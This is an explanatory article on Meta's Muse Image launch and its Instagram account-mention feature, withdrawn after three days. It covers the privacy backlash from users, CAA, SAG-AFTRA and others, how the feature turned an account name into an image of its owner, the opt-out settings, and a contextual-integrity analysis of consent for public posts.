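# Meta's Muse Image and the withdrawn Instagram account-mention feature

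## What Meta launched on 7 July 2026 and withdrew three days later

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse Image, an artificial-intelligence model that makes and edits pictures from written requests, on 7 July 2026. The launch included a feature that let users type @ and the name of a public Instagram account to get new images based on that account's photos. Adults with public accounts were included unless they switched the feature off, and Meta did not tell them when someone used their photos. Instagram users, actors, a talent agency, privacy groups and an Australian member of parliament objected. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July but kept the model.

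Many headlines blurred the difference between the account-mention feature and Muse Image itself. Stan (2026) wrote in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, on the technology site The Next Web, as though Meta had withdrawn the image generator. In the Australian trade press, AdNews reported in *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) that Meta had pulled Muse Image, while Mediaweek reported the same day in *Meta kills AI feature after privacy backlash* (2026) that it remained available. Clara Fulks, founder of a digital-literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow News for *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* that there was "a little bit of a misconception about what Meta pulled".

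### The terms

Muse Image generates pictures for Meta AI, the company's chatbot, which is available as a standalone app, on the web and inside Meta's social apps. It was the first image generator from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Alexandr Wang heads. Muse Spark, the lab's language model, helps plan a picture and look up information before Muse Image generates it.

Anyone can see the posts of a public Instagram account, but only followers approved by the owner can see those of a private account. A likeness is a recognisable depiction of a particular person, whether made by a camera, an illustrator or a model. Under an opt-in rule, a person's data is not used until that person agrees, while an opt-out rule includes the person until he or she objects. Critics often complained that Meta had automatically "opted in" every public account, although they were describing an opt-out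 rule.

Meta wrote of "@-mentioning" an account, and the withdrawn function is easiest to call the account-mention feature.

### The launch

Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), is time-stamped 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 7 July. Most of it concerned uses other than the account-mention feature. Meta suggested restoring an old family photo, erasing a stranger from the background of a shot, turning oneself into a claymation character, or photographing a room and asking Meta AI to refurnish it with products on sale online. Instagram Stories gained more than 30 new effects. According to Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt*, the release began in the United States, through the Meta AI app, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta promised to bring the model to Facebook and Messenger soon and to advertisers within weeks, and was already developing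 a video model.

Meta introduced the account-mention feature in a paragraph that it has since deleted but that MacRumors reproduced in *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026). Meta suggested naming an account when designing an event invitation, mocking up a joint creative project or making a personalised graphic. These are things that friends and collaborators do, and Engadget likewise described the feature as a way to tag a friend. Engadget also guessed that Meta had a commercial motive and wanted the kind of interest that OpenAI's Sora, an app that has since closed, had briefly attracted by letting people make videos of their friends.

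But a stranger could name any adult's public account in a prompt unless its owner had opted out. The security firm Malwarebytes wrote in a blog post, summarised by the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, that the idea loses its appeal when the account belongs to someone else.

### First reports and users' warnings

The default drew attention on the first day. Barmann (2026), in *Meta Once Again Steps In It, Releases AI Image Tool*, credited The Verge with the first report that anyone's public Instagram photos could become material for other people's images. Barmann also cited a TechCrunch report of 7 July that people began objecting almost as soon as Meta had made its announcement. (Barmann's own headline, for the San Francisco news site SFist, overshot: it had "all Facebook photos" at risk, although the feature drew on public Instagram accounts and Muse Image had not yet reached Facebook.)

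By 7:24 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July, Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) had reported, with credit to Wired, that Instagram's "Sharing and reuse" menu had two new switches, one for Posts and one for Reels, Instagram's short videos. Both were on by default. The article also pointed to Instagram's support page, where Meta told account owners that they would not be notified about content that others made with its AI features. Critics could therefore learn about the default and the lack of notifications from Meta's own settings and help text.

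Users warned others about the feature. An app developer on X called it "a privacy landmine waiting to detonate", a phrase that Barmann repeated on 8 July and that also appeared in The New York Times. Marques Brownlee, a consumer technology reviewer with a very large online following, pointed out that Instagram had included every public account by default instead of asking people to opt in. Another user, whom Free Press Journal identified only as Aravind, wrote that anyone could now clone another person's face, and recommended leaving Meta's apps altogether. According to Straight Arrow News, a news account told its 3.3 million followers that Meta had "just enrolled you in something gross".

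Much of this traffic was practical. The Good Law Project, a British non-profit that campaigns through the courts, posted a video showing how to turn the feature off. The actor Hannah Einbinder, who won an Emmy for the comedy *Hacks*, urged people on Instagram to turn it off. Fox 5 New York's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026) listed the steps on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported "outrage from many Instagram users" in an article mainly about a different Meta model. Individual social media posts are better evidence of how strongly some people felt than of how many Instagram users agreed.

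### The organised objections

Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, represents actors and other public figures, who earn money by deciding where their faces appear. Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) reports that CAA took its concerns to Meta on its clients' behalf and then made them public. CAA said that no third party, including AI models, should use anyone's name, image, likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent". It asked Meta to protect people's likenesses on Muse Image by default and let those willing to share theirs opt in. It also wanted artists to be able to set their own terms. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* carries a fuller version of the statement, which says this would include restricting uses, monitoring them and preventing endorsements that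 the artist had never authorised.

SAG-AFTRA is the largest American union of actors and also represents other media professionals. On Thursday 9 July, it posted on X to recommend that its members and all other Instagram users opt out, and it included instructions. The union also rejected the opt-out rule itself. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, 2026) quotes its statement to Reuters, which demanded "a clear and conspicuous opt-in". The union said anything less was unacceptable and badly misjudged public feeling about the dangers.

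Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy organisation, spoke for ordinary account holders. In *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, J.B. Branch, who directs the organisation's work on federal AI policy, accused Meta of having "chosen the creepiest possible path". The organisation complained that Meta asked nobody for permission, did not notify people when others used their images, put the off switch several layers deep in the settings, and left existing AI images in place after a person had opted out. Branch said Congress should require companies to obtain affirmative consent before they use a person's image or likeness in AI products.

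In Australia, Allegra Spender, the independent federal member of parliament for the Sydney electorate of Wentworth, opted out herself, said that she was "really worried" about the tool, and launched a petition. She argued that Meta had automatically included Australians with public accounts, and she asked the federal government to make opt-in the default for any platform feature that touches on privacy. "It should always have been opt-in," she wrote. She also sought stronger digital privacy laws and a legal duty of care for social media companies. Because the release began in the United States, many of these Australians could have appeared in other people's images before they could make their own.

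Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia had also objected and called on the country's privacy regulator to investigate. The regulator declined to discuss individual complaints but said people should have practical, fair choices, including "genuine consent for secondary uses" of their information.

### Three complaints, and Meta's first defence

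These objections contain three separate complaints: that Meta did not obtain consent beforehand, that it did not notify people afterwards, and that people would abuse the feature. Meta could have fixed any one of these without fixing the others. If it had alerted people to every image, they would have learned of uses they had never agreed to. An opt-in rule would have protected those who stayed out, but those who joined could still have appeared in degrading or deceptive images. With a perfect filter against such images, Meta would still not have asked anyone for consent.

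The critics all objected to the lack of prior consent. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, told The Guardian that people who posted public photos years ago could not have expected an image generator to use them (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*). The social-media specialist Sarah Whittle raised the harder case of people, including children, who appear in someone else's public photos. Only the account's owner could turn off this use of the photos, so a friend or passer-by who appeared in them could not.

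Fewer critics focused on whether people would be notified about images of them. Public Citizen raised this explicitly, and CAA's wish to monitor uses depends on it, since an artist cannot monitor images that nobody discloses. Ticong pointed out that others could copy and repost an unwanted image without the person in it ever seeing the original.

Critics feared different kinds of abuse. CAA worried about false endorsements, and SAG-AFTRA about "nonconsensual digital replicas", meaning convincing imitations of a performer that the performer has not approved. Many users feared deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images of real people. Earlier in 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an outcry over sexualised deepfakes. In these statements, the critics warned about what the account-mention feature made easy, but did not point to a particular abusive image already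 made with it.

Meta first defended the design. A spokesperson said that the company had built Muse Image "with strong controls and safety guardrails from day one". The feature automatically excluded private accounts and those of users under 18, and adults with public accounts could opt out "with just a couple clicks", as Tubefilter quoted the statement. Meta told Axios that the tool had built-in protections against images that break its policies, including violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Anyone could report an objectionable image. Meta did not explain in these replies why it left account owners uninformed.

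### The removal

Alexandr Wang responded in remarks that Axios published after SAG-AFTRA's Thursday post, before Meta changed its policy. "We're definitely receiving a lot of the feedback," he said, adding that the company was being thoughtful about the product's next steps. He made no commitments, but unlike the spokesperson who had defended the design, he treated it as open to change.

The public learned of the withdrawal on Friday 10 July, when Dylan Byers, a journalist at the American news outlet Puck, posted a statement from Meta on X. Hall (2026), in *Meta removes feature that let users generate AI images*, reported it on the technology site 9to5Mac at 3:37 p.m. Pacific time, eight minutes before the timestamp on Meta's update to its own announcement. By that timestamp, the feature had lasted a little under 77 hours. At 4:27 p.m., Lindsay (2026), in the Hollywood trade press article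 *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*, linked the decision to the outcry from users, CAA and SAG-AFTRA.

In the update, Meta explained that it had meant the feature to help with creative work while leaving account owners in control of how others used their public posts. The emphasis on control was new, since the launch paragraph had presented the feature only as a creative convenience. Meta then acknowledged feedback that the feature had "missed the mark" and said it was no longer available.

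CAA, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Spender had all called for consent in advance. An opt-in version of the feature could have met that demand, but Meta removed the feature without offering one. A SAG-AFTRA spokesperson told Reuters that a feature encouraging nonconsensual replicas was unwise and that dropping it was "the responsible thing to do". Spender welcomed the removal on Instagram as one step forward, and also asked for opt-in social media algorithms and stronger obligations on platforms to deal with harmful content.

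## How naming an account produced an image of its owner

To draw a particular person, an image generator needs pictures of them. Users normally find and upload the photos themselves. With the account-mention feature, users supplied a username and Meta's software collected the photos from Instagram.

Meta explained the feature in one paragraph of its launch announcement, which the Nigerian trade publication Marketing Edge reposted in full. After describing the creative uses, the paragraph ended by promising account owners "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time". The passage that MacRumors quoted does not include that sentence. Meta had therefore already mentioned control at launch, before it did so again on 10 July.

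Most of the public detail about the image model comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), a longer research post from the same day. Meta did not discuss account mentions in that post, so some of the steps between a username and a finished picture are inferred from Meta's general statements about the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that a user wants a picture of a friend as a lighthouse keeper and types the friend's username into the prompt.

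| Step | What happened | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | The user typed a request in the Meta AI app, with @ and the friend's Instagram username. | Meta described this at launch. |
| 2. Eligibility | The system checked that the account was public, belonged to an adult and had not opted out. | Meta stated the three conditions. That the check ran at each request is an inference. |
| 3. Photos | Meta AI took public photos from the account. | Meta described this at launch, but did not explain how the system chose the photos. |
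| 4. Plan | Muse Spark interpreted the request, looked up anything it needed and planned the layout. | Meta described this for Muse Image in general. |
| 5. Composition | Muse Image combined the friend's likeness with the lighthouse and the costume. | Meta documented composition from several pictures. That Instagram photos entered the model this way is an inference. |
| 6. Revision | Muse Image checked its draft, corrected it where necessary and returned a picture with an invisible watermark. | Meta described this for Muse Image in general. |

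The eligibility check used Instagram's existing permissions. Users could already reuse one another's public posts in remixes, templates and stickers, and the help page MacRumors quoted added Meta's AI features to that list. According to Engadget, people's existing Instagram reuse settings also applied to the new feature. Someone who had restricted reuse before July, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI, could therefore be excluded from the feature from the start.

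The third step is the least clear. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* describes Meta AI as pulling publicly visible photos from the named profile, which matches Meta's own wording. But a typical Instagram account also includes photos of friends, children, pets and meals, so the system had to identify the owner's face before it could draw the owner. It might have used the profile picture, the captions or the face that appeared most often, but Meta did not explain which. The method also matters legally, because some laws give special protection to measurements of a face.

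It is also unclear whether the system used video. Instagram's settings covered both Posts and Reels, but Meta's launch paragraph mentioned only "public photos".

The later steps are better documented. According to TechRepublic's *Meta's Muse Image Explained*, Wang said that Muse Spark helps interpret the prompt, research the picture and plan it. Meta later gave software developers a similar description, of a model that plans the layout before drawing.

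Muse Image can then take elements from many pictures at once, including people, clothing, objects, styles and surroundings. Meta says that a prompt can mix text and images in a single sequence. This suggests that the account-mention feature simply put the account's photos into the prompt alongside the username, and the model used the rest of the sentence as instructions for what to do with them.

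### Muse Image as an agent

Meta built Muse Image as an agent, a model that takes several actions in a row, uses other software and checks the results before it finishes. Many other image generators turn a prompt directly into a picture.

Muse Image can search the web for current facts and visual references, so Instagram was not its only source of images. Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* lists web images and Facebook Marketplace products among the model's materials.

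Another tool lets Muse Image write and run code, which helps with pictures that have to be exact, such as charts and QR codes. A program draws the chart accurately, and the model uses the result as a guide for the final image. Meta reports that in an internal test, the model produced better results with search than without it.

Muse Image also revises its own work. It can edit a small area when a detail is wrong, start again when larger parts are wrong, or try another approach, such as running a search. Meta says it did not design this behaviour, which emerged during reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Revised images earned higher rewards because they were better, so revision became more common.

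In Meta's published example, the model lays out a glossy magazine page that combines a fashion portrait with a mathematical proof. It searches for reference images and assembles the page, then finds that the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers lacks its division sign. It corrects the formula to S = n(n + 1) / 2 and checks the page again. The same process could in principle correct a poor likeness in a portrait, although Meta gave no example of that. Meta describes the reward in terms of image quality. The eligibility check, which came before any drawing began, dealt with whether the person in the picture had given permission.

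Meta found that Muse Image makes better pictures when it uses more computation on a request. The company measured quality with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. People choose between pairs of images, and the ratings summarise how often each version of the model wins. On the standard scale, a version rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

The rating R rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation C, so R ≈ a + b log C, where a and b are constants. Each doubling of C adds about the same number of points, so equal gains require more and more computation. C includes the computation used to generate both the model's reasoning text and the visual units from which it builds the image.

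The simplest way to use the computation is to generate several images and keep the best one. Meta found that this helped at first but the benefit soon levelled off. The same amount of computation helped more when the model used it for reasoning, and more still when the model combined reasoning with tools. Meta made these measurements itself and did not report separate results for images of real people.

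The website Arena ranks AI models by people's votes between pairs of outputs. As of 5 July 2026, two days before the launch, Muse Image was second in Arena's rankings for making an image from text, editing one image and editing several images together. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was first in all three, while Google's Nano Banana and xAI's Grok Imagine ranked below Muse Image.

Arena's ranking for several images is the closest to the account-mention feature, which also combined pictures from different sources. But voters choose the image they prefer, which may not be the one that looks most like a particular person.

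### What a reporter got when she tried it

Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face* gives more direct evidence about likeness. Hillary K. Grigonis, a wedding and portrait photographer who leads the site's US coverage, first named herself. Meta AI refused to make a picture of her, although she was logged in to her own account. She attributed the refusal to her reuse settings, which were already restrictive before the launch. The switch was still off after she installed the Instagram update that contained it.

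Grigonis tried three usernames, including her own, before she found a public profile with settings that allowed the feature to work. Meta AI then produced a fake image that looked a lot like the real person. The refusals she received suggest that the eligibility check worked in at least some cases, and her success confirms that account owners could be included without doing anything. But the sample is tiny, and she could inspect only her own account's settings, so the reason for any other refusal is less certain.

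She also tested whether the feature could copy a photographer's style. It copied hers when she was logged in as herself and named her own work. When she tried from a different account, Meta AI replied that it could not use her photography account as inspiration and suggested that she describe the style instead: "I can match that look without needing the specific account."

The article's headline warns that Muse Image imitates photographers' styles, and the trial shows that it could take a style from an account. A stranger's attempt to copy a photographer who had opted out failed. A stranger could presumably have copied a photographer who had left reuse on, but Grigonis does not report testing this.

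Her result also shows that naming an account could produce something other than a portrait of its owner. A wedding photographer's account consists largely of other people's faces, while the photographer contributes the light, colour and composition. Muse Image could draw on the faces or the style, depending on the prompt. Meta AI offered to imitate the style from a written description, so opting out could keep a photographer's pictures out of the request without preventing Meta AI from imitating their style.

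### Reference images and training data

A reference image is a picture that someone gives a model along with a request, to guide what the result looks like. It strongly affects that one result but does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A company adjusts those earlier, during training, as it runs a very large collection of data through the model. Each photo in the collection changes the parameters slightly, which has a small effect on everything the model later makes.

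The account-mention feature used photos as references. Meta said at launch that tagging a username let Meta AI use public photos "to build a visual", and its 10 July update mentioned accounts that people "want to reference". Training alone would be very unlikely to produce the same result for most people, because one person's photos are a tiny share of the training data and the model would have to link them to a username.

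Some accounts confused training an image generator with generating images of a person. *Meta's AI Image Tool Uses Your Instagram Photos by Default* (Torres, 2026) said that the tool "trains on public Instagram photos and Reels by default" and that the opt-out covered both training and generation. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), from the law firm CMS, made a similar mistake about the protest by presenting the use of public posts for training as the central concern. The actors' union, the talent agency and the privacy groups had objected mainly to what other users could do with a person's likeness.

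Meta also trained Muse Image on public posts, so the confusion is understandable. It had trained earlier models the same way. Its *Privacy Matters* (2023) says that public Instagram and Facebook posts, "including photos and text", were part of the data for the AI features it launched that year. Meta's general page about its training data also lists public posts from both networks and people's interactions with its AI features.

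Meta described Muse Image's training data in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union dated 6 July, the day before the launch. Meta reported more than 10 trillion tokens of images and video. (A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or a piece of a picture.) The sources included "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook", licensed data, material from the web and data from users' interactions with the model. Collection ran up to April 2026, so a photo posted in June would have come too late for training but could have served as a reference in July.

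The summary contains little detail beyond that. Meta gave no separate figure for Instagram photos and often referred readers to other web pages. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed the summary on 21 July and gave it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, with some of the lowest marks for the section on public data sources (*Muse Image*, 2026). The summary is good evidence that Meta trained on public posts, but nobody can use it to find out whether a particular photo was among them.

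A picture that one user made of another with the feature could also have become training data for a later model. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) quotes Meta as saying that it may train on people's interactions with its AI, including images they ask Meta AI to create. Meta has not said whether it trained on any image from the three days in July.

### Two separate ways to opt out

The Instagram switch controlled whether other people could reuse an account's posts, including with Meta's AI. Objecting to AI training required a separate procedure. Martisiute's *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training*, a guide from the data-removal company DeleteMe updated in September 2026, explains that the user submits an objection, which Meta then reviews. In a 2025 version of the objection form, Meta promised that after an objection it would not use the person's public information from its products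 for "future development and improvement" of its generative AI models.

That promise covered only the development of models, so someone who had objected to training could still have appeared in a picture that another user requested through the account-mention feature. Turning off reuse on Instagram did not count as an objection to training. When Meta removed the feature on 10 July, it ended the use of photos through account mentions but did not change its policy on training.

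The objection to training also had limits. It applied only to future work, so it could not remove a photo's influence from a finished model. Meta warned that it might still process information about people who had objected, or who had never used its products, if they appeared in a picture someone else had shared publicly. In November 2024, Axios reported that Meta let users opt out of training only in Brazil and Europe, although Meta said it would not use deleted public posts for future training.

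### Whether the feature used Facebook photos

Some reports said the feature also covered public Facebook accounts. The website of the radio station Kiss Richmond said Meta had automatically included everyone with a public Instagram or Facebook account, and cited The New York Times for its description of the tool. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Image Model Puts Instagram to Work* summarises Wired's early report, which is sometimes linked with the same claim, as being about public Instagram usernames.

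Meta's own text supports the narrower version. The launch paragraph in Marketing Edge refers to "Instagram accounts" and "specific Instagram profiles", and the help page refers to "your Instagram content". The announcement also says that Facebook Marketplace supplied products for redesigned rooms and that Meta planned to bring Muse Image to Facebook later, but neither would have let a user name a Facebook account and get pictures of its owner. Meta did train Muse Image on public Facebook posts.

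## Whether a public post permits any later use

The account-mention feature drew on photos that people had already put in public view, and the best defence of it starts there. Meta did not set out this defence in its July statements, which dwelt on controls and guardrails. But its parts were familiar, and together they make a serious argument:

1. The owner of the account chose to make it public.
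2. Anyone could already look at the photos and save copies.
3. Instagram's terms already let other people reuse public posts, for example in remixes.
4. Other image generators accept the same photos if someone uploads them.
5. The feature therefore added convenience and exposed nobody to anything new.

Meta's critics granted parts of the argument that a public post permits later use. *Meta's new AI, Muse, lets anyone edit your Instagram photos* (2026), a post by the encrypted email company Tuta, concedes that people could always screenshot someone's photo and put it into another AI tool. The law firm CMS called the underlying technology "not particularly novel".

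### What owners had already allowed

Instagram accounts are either public or private, so the setting doesn't let owners specify which later uses of their posts they accept. Being public is also the only practical choice for a baker or a musician who finds customers there, and Ticong notes that going private may not suit people who rely on being visible. A public account shows that its owner wanted an audience, but it is much weaker evidence of what the owner would let that audience make from the posts.

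Even on public accounts, Instagram treated viewing and downloading as separate permissions. It tells owners of these accounts that anyone can download their reels unless they turn downloads off, so an owner could already allow viewing and refuse downloading. People could view and save the photos, but a saved copy shows what the original showed, such as the owner on a beach last August. The feature could show the owner in a place he or she had never visited, and permission to look at the beach photo does not obviously extend to that.

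The point about Instagram's terms is weaker than it looks, because the permission for AI use was much newer than the permission for other photo reuse. In *Introducing New Ways to Collaborate and Create With Reels* (2022), Meta announced that users would soon be able to remix public photos, which means working someone else's photo into a reel of their own. Android Authority reported that Meta updated Instagram's policies to allow AI-generated content from public profiles only when it announced Muse Image. Meta could therefore hardly claim that owners had accepted this use earlier.

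Remixes also came with conditions. Instagram says a remix carries the words "Remix with" and the original creator's username, which anyone can tap to watch the original. Meta did not promise such credit for account mentions in its launch paragraph. Users also cannot remix feed videos shared before remixing existed. The help page that MacRumors quoted in July similarly limited ordinary reuse to photos "shared after reuse became available", but its separate sentence about AI features had no date limit. It was therefore unclear whether a stranger's prompt could use photos from 2013.

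Other generators accepted uploaded photos, as does Meta AI, but what they will do with a photo of a real person has changed over time. According to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, OpenAI strictly banned realistic depictions of public figures in DALL·E 2 in 2022 but had loosened some of its safeguards by 2025. More importantly, even if people could make such pictures with other tools, the person pictured may still have grounds to complain. Meta's role also differed from that of a company that receives an upload from a stranger, because people had given their photos to Instagram and Meta then supplied them to whoever typed the username.

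### Why convenience can add exposure

Even if all the premises held, the conclusion would still depend on defining exposure by what others can do, when most people's risk depends on what others bother to do.

*The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), from the Identity Theft Resource Center, points out that the feature required only a username. Without it, someone who wanted to make a picture of a colleague had to collect and upload photos first. The feature therefore gave nobody a new ability, but it removed a few minutes' work. That work would not have stopped a determined stalker, but it does deter idle or mildly malicious people, who are far more numerous. If a thousand people briefly wanted to see this colleague in an embarrassing picture, and ten of them would upload photos while two hundred would type a username, the feature would increase the number of pictures twentyfold.

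An image tool inside an app people already use attracts users who would never have looked for one, and ChatGPT gives some idea of the scale. According to USENIX, after OpenAI extended GPT-4o's image generation to all ChatGPT users in 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, or about five each. Image generators had been available for years by then, but GPT-4o was also a better and much-publicised model, so ease of use explains only part of the surge.

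An official button also affects what users think they are allowed to do. Someone who saves a stranger's photo and uploads it elsewhere may at least notice that the stranger was not consulted. Meta, however, invited people to tag accounts and suggested cheerful reasons to do it. Digital Camera World's reporter found that the system also rejected some accounts. A user whose request was rejected for one account but produced a picture for the next could reasonably have concluded that the second person had agreed, even though that person may never have heard of the feature.

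So the claim of "no new exposure" is roughly right about someone with a determined enemy. For everybody else it is probably wrong.

### What people could have expected

Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Guardian that this was a new use of photos people had been posting publicly for years, and one they had never considered when they signed up. He concluded that the setting should "absolutely be opt-in" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*).

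His argument relies on a view most people hold in ordinary life, that agreeing to something covers only what a person could reasonably have had in mind. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder has not agreed to its later use in a burglary. A person who posted graduation photos in 2014 could foresee that strangers might look at them, copy them or make fun of them. But an ordinary user would not have considered that a machine might redraw the graduate in any scene a stranger described.

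Klosowski's argument from unforeseen use has two weaknesses. Nobody foresees every use of what they publish, and a rule requiring fresh permission for each unforeseen use would also have applied to search engines and web archives, which few people now want to abolish. The argument is therefore incomplete without an account of which unforeseen uses matter. It also weakens with time, because a person who opened a public account on 9 July, after a day of headlines, could foresee the feature. Taken alone, the argument supports a cut-off date like the one Instagram applied to remixes, which would have protected old photos and left new ones available, but it does not justify an opt-in rule for everybody.

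Surveys could partly show what people expected, but the polling around the launch was poor. Android Authority asked its readers whether they would let Instagram use their posts for AI content, and 324 had voted at one count. The respondents chose to take part, and the poll appeared below an article that recommended turning the setting off, so its results can't be taken to represent Instagram's users.

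### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, developed a theory that helps explain which unexpected uses of information violate privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) addresses surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy handled poorly because the people being watched had not hidden anything. She proposed judging the collection or sharing of information by the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it, and counting it as a privacy violation if it breaks them.

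Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) quotes Helen Nissenbaum's claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow", and concludes that being in public does not mean "anything goes". Some of these norms concern what is appropriate to reveal. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Others concern distribution, or where the information may go next.

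In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) writes that the theory of contextual integrity is concerned only with "whether the flow is appropriate, not whether it takes place at all". To judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, one first describes it by five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. One then compares the old practice with the new.

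She uses this method against the defence that "public is public". For example, going through the five parameters shows what changes when officials put paper court records online. The officials may say that nothing has changed, because anyone could always read them at the courthouse. The same comparison works for an Instagram photo.

| Parameter | Someone looks at a public holiday photo | A stranger names the account in a prompt |
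|---|---|---|
| Subject | The owner and anyone else in the photo | The owner, and possibly others in the photos |
| Sender | The owner, who chose the photo and the caption | Meta AI, which took photos from the account |
| Recipient | People browsing Instagram | The stranger, and anyone the stranger shows |
| Type of information | A record of something that happened | A face, separated from the occasion and put into an invented scene |
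| Transmission principle | The photo appears under the owner's name, and the owner can delete it | The stranger need not ask, the owner receives no notice, and opting out leaves the picture in place |

Only the subject stays much the same. That is enough to put the new practice in doubt, but a changed flow is not automatically wrong. Nissenbaum holds that the purposes of a setting define it, so the remaining step is to ask whether the new flow serves them. Suppose that people post on Instagram to keep up with friends and to show their work. A friend who turns someone's photos into a birthday invitation serves the first purpose quite well, so the theory permits this use. A stranger who puts the same face into an invented scene serves neither purpose. Meta based eligibility on the account, and nothing in the company's description suggests that it considered the relationship between the two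 people.

This supplies what Klosowski's argument is missing. A search engine that leads someone to a public photo still shows it as its owner posted it. The account-mention feature changed the sender, the content and the conditions, whether the photo was posted the day before or in 2014.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), an article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, predicts that if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal standard, it would systematically favour companies that want data over the individuals it is supposed to protect. Applying the theory to Instagram requires deciding what kind of setting Instagram is, and Meta could plausibly describe it as a place where people have remixed one another's posts for years. On that description, an AI remix looks like the next step in an established custom. A company can also change the norms by releasing a feature and waiting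 for people to get used to it. If Meta had kept this feature running until 2031, a new generation of users might have regarded it as normal, and a theory that starts from existing norms would then have offered weaker grounds for objecting to it.

Nissenbaum has a partial answer, because her definition refers to *legitimate* norms, and a habit that a company has imposed on people may not be legitimate. But deciding which norms are legitimate requires the kind of moral judgement on which Meta and its critics disagree, so the theory can't settle disputes mechanically. The objection matters less in this case, because the feature fails even under the description most generous to Meta. Remixing had its own norms, including credit to the creator and a cut-off date for older videos, and Meta's published description of account mentions included neither.

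### People in someone else's photos

The discussion so far concerns the account owner, as did Meta's statements in July. The update to Meta's announcement referred to people's control over "their public content", but a photo one person posts of a dinner with friends can show six people's faces. The opt-out and the exclusions for private accounts and users under 18 applied to accounts rather than to the people pictured. The only protection Meta described that covered everyone was its ban on violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

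Meta had already considered such people as sources of data. Naidu (2025) reports in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's December 2025 privacy policy covers information that others give Meta's AI about a user. But in July, Meta did not say what Meta AI would do with the other five people at the dinner.

The generated images may not have included other people who appeared in the account owner's photos. Ticong says that mentioning an account placed "a person from its posts" into a scene. Proton (2026), which sells privacy software, warned that the images could also show other people from the owner's photos, including "children with no power of consent". Neither source describes a test in which this happened. Either way, Meta AI used photos that these people were in, which raises the question of who could have agreed on their behalf.

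A woman who keeps her own account private can still appear in a friend's public post, where her privacy setting does not protect her. Her friend can consent for himself, but his only authority over her image comes from a loose understanding among friends that group photos go online, and that understanding concerns who will see them. She could ask him to turn off reuse for that one post, which Digital Camera World says is possible from the post's menu, but only if she knows the photo exists. The opt-in rule that CAA and SAG-AFTRA wanted would not protect her either, because her friend's consent would cover his whole account. She would need a rule that required permission from each person pictured.

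Parents can consent on behalf of a young child, on the understanding that they act in the child's interest. But a father who posts a picture of the first day at school has decided only that people may see it. He has not considered whether strangers may make new pictures from it, and it is hard to see how agreeing to that would benefit the child. Meta's age rule kept a 15-year-old's own account out of the feature, but Meta described no protection for photos of the same teenager on a parent's account.

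Women's Agenda's *Instagram's creepy new feature can take your content for AI manipulation* reports that eSafe Kids, an Australian organisation, sent a warning to early years services, schools and clubs as well as to parents. A nursery that posts a class photo normally relies on the parents' permission to publish it, and it cannot permit other uses that the parents did not agree to.

A wedding photographer's clients have usually agreed only that the photographer may show the pictures as examples of work. The photographer can agree to others reusing the composition and style, and might even welcome imitators, but only the couple can agree to the reuse of their faces. Yet the photographer alone controls the account's settings, and has a business reason to keep it public. A careful photographer could ask clients about AI reuse in the contract, which would give the couple a say but not their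 guests.

It is harder to protect politicians and celebrities by requiring consent, because citizens need to be able to depict a minister without the minister's approval. If CAA's demand for documented consent applied to every picture, it would rule out newspaper cartoons. The demand makes more sense for the cases CAA had in mind, such as an invented endorsement, which exploits the commercial value of an actor's face and misleads the public. Public office also doesn't justify using everything on an account. A senator's speech is fair material for comment, but a holiday photo may show the senator's children, who have not sought office.

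Meta states on its current help page that users can generate images of "certain public figures", but does not list them. Users can therefore still make such images with Meta AI, even though Meta has removed account mentions.

Parody is the clearest case where asking for consent would defeat the purpose, since the people who most deserve mockery are the least likely to agree to it. Two conditions seem to separate it from abuse. Viewers must be able to tell that the picture is a joke, which is easier with a drawn caricature than with a realistic photo of something that never happened. The target should also have done something that concerns the public. A picture ridiculing a classmate's looks may be funny to those who share it, but he has no public role that would justify overriding his refusal.

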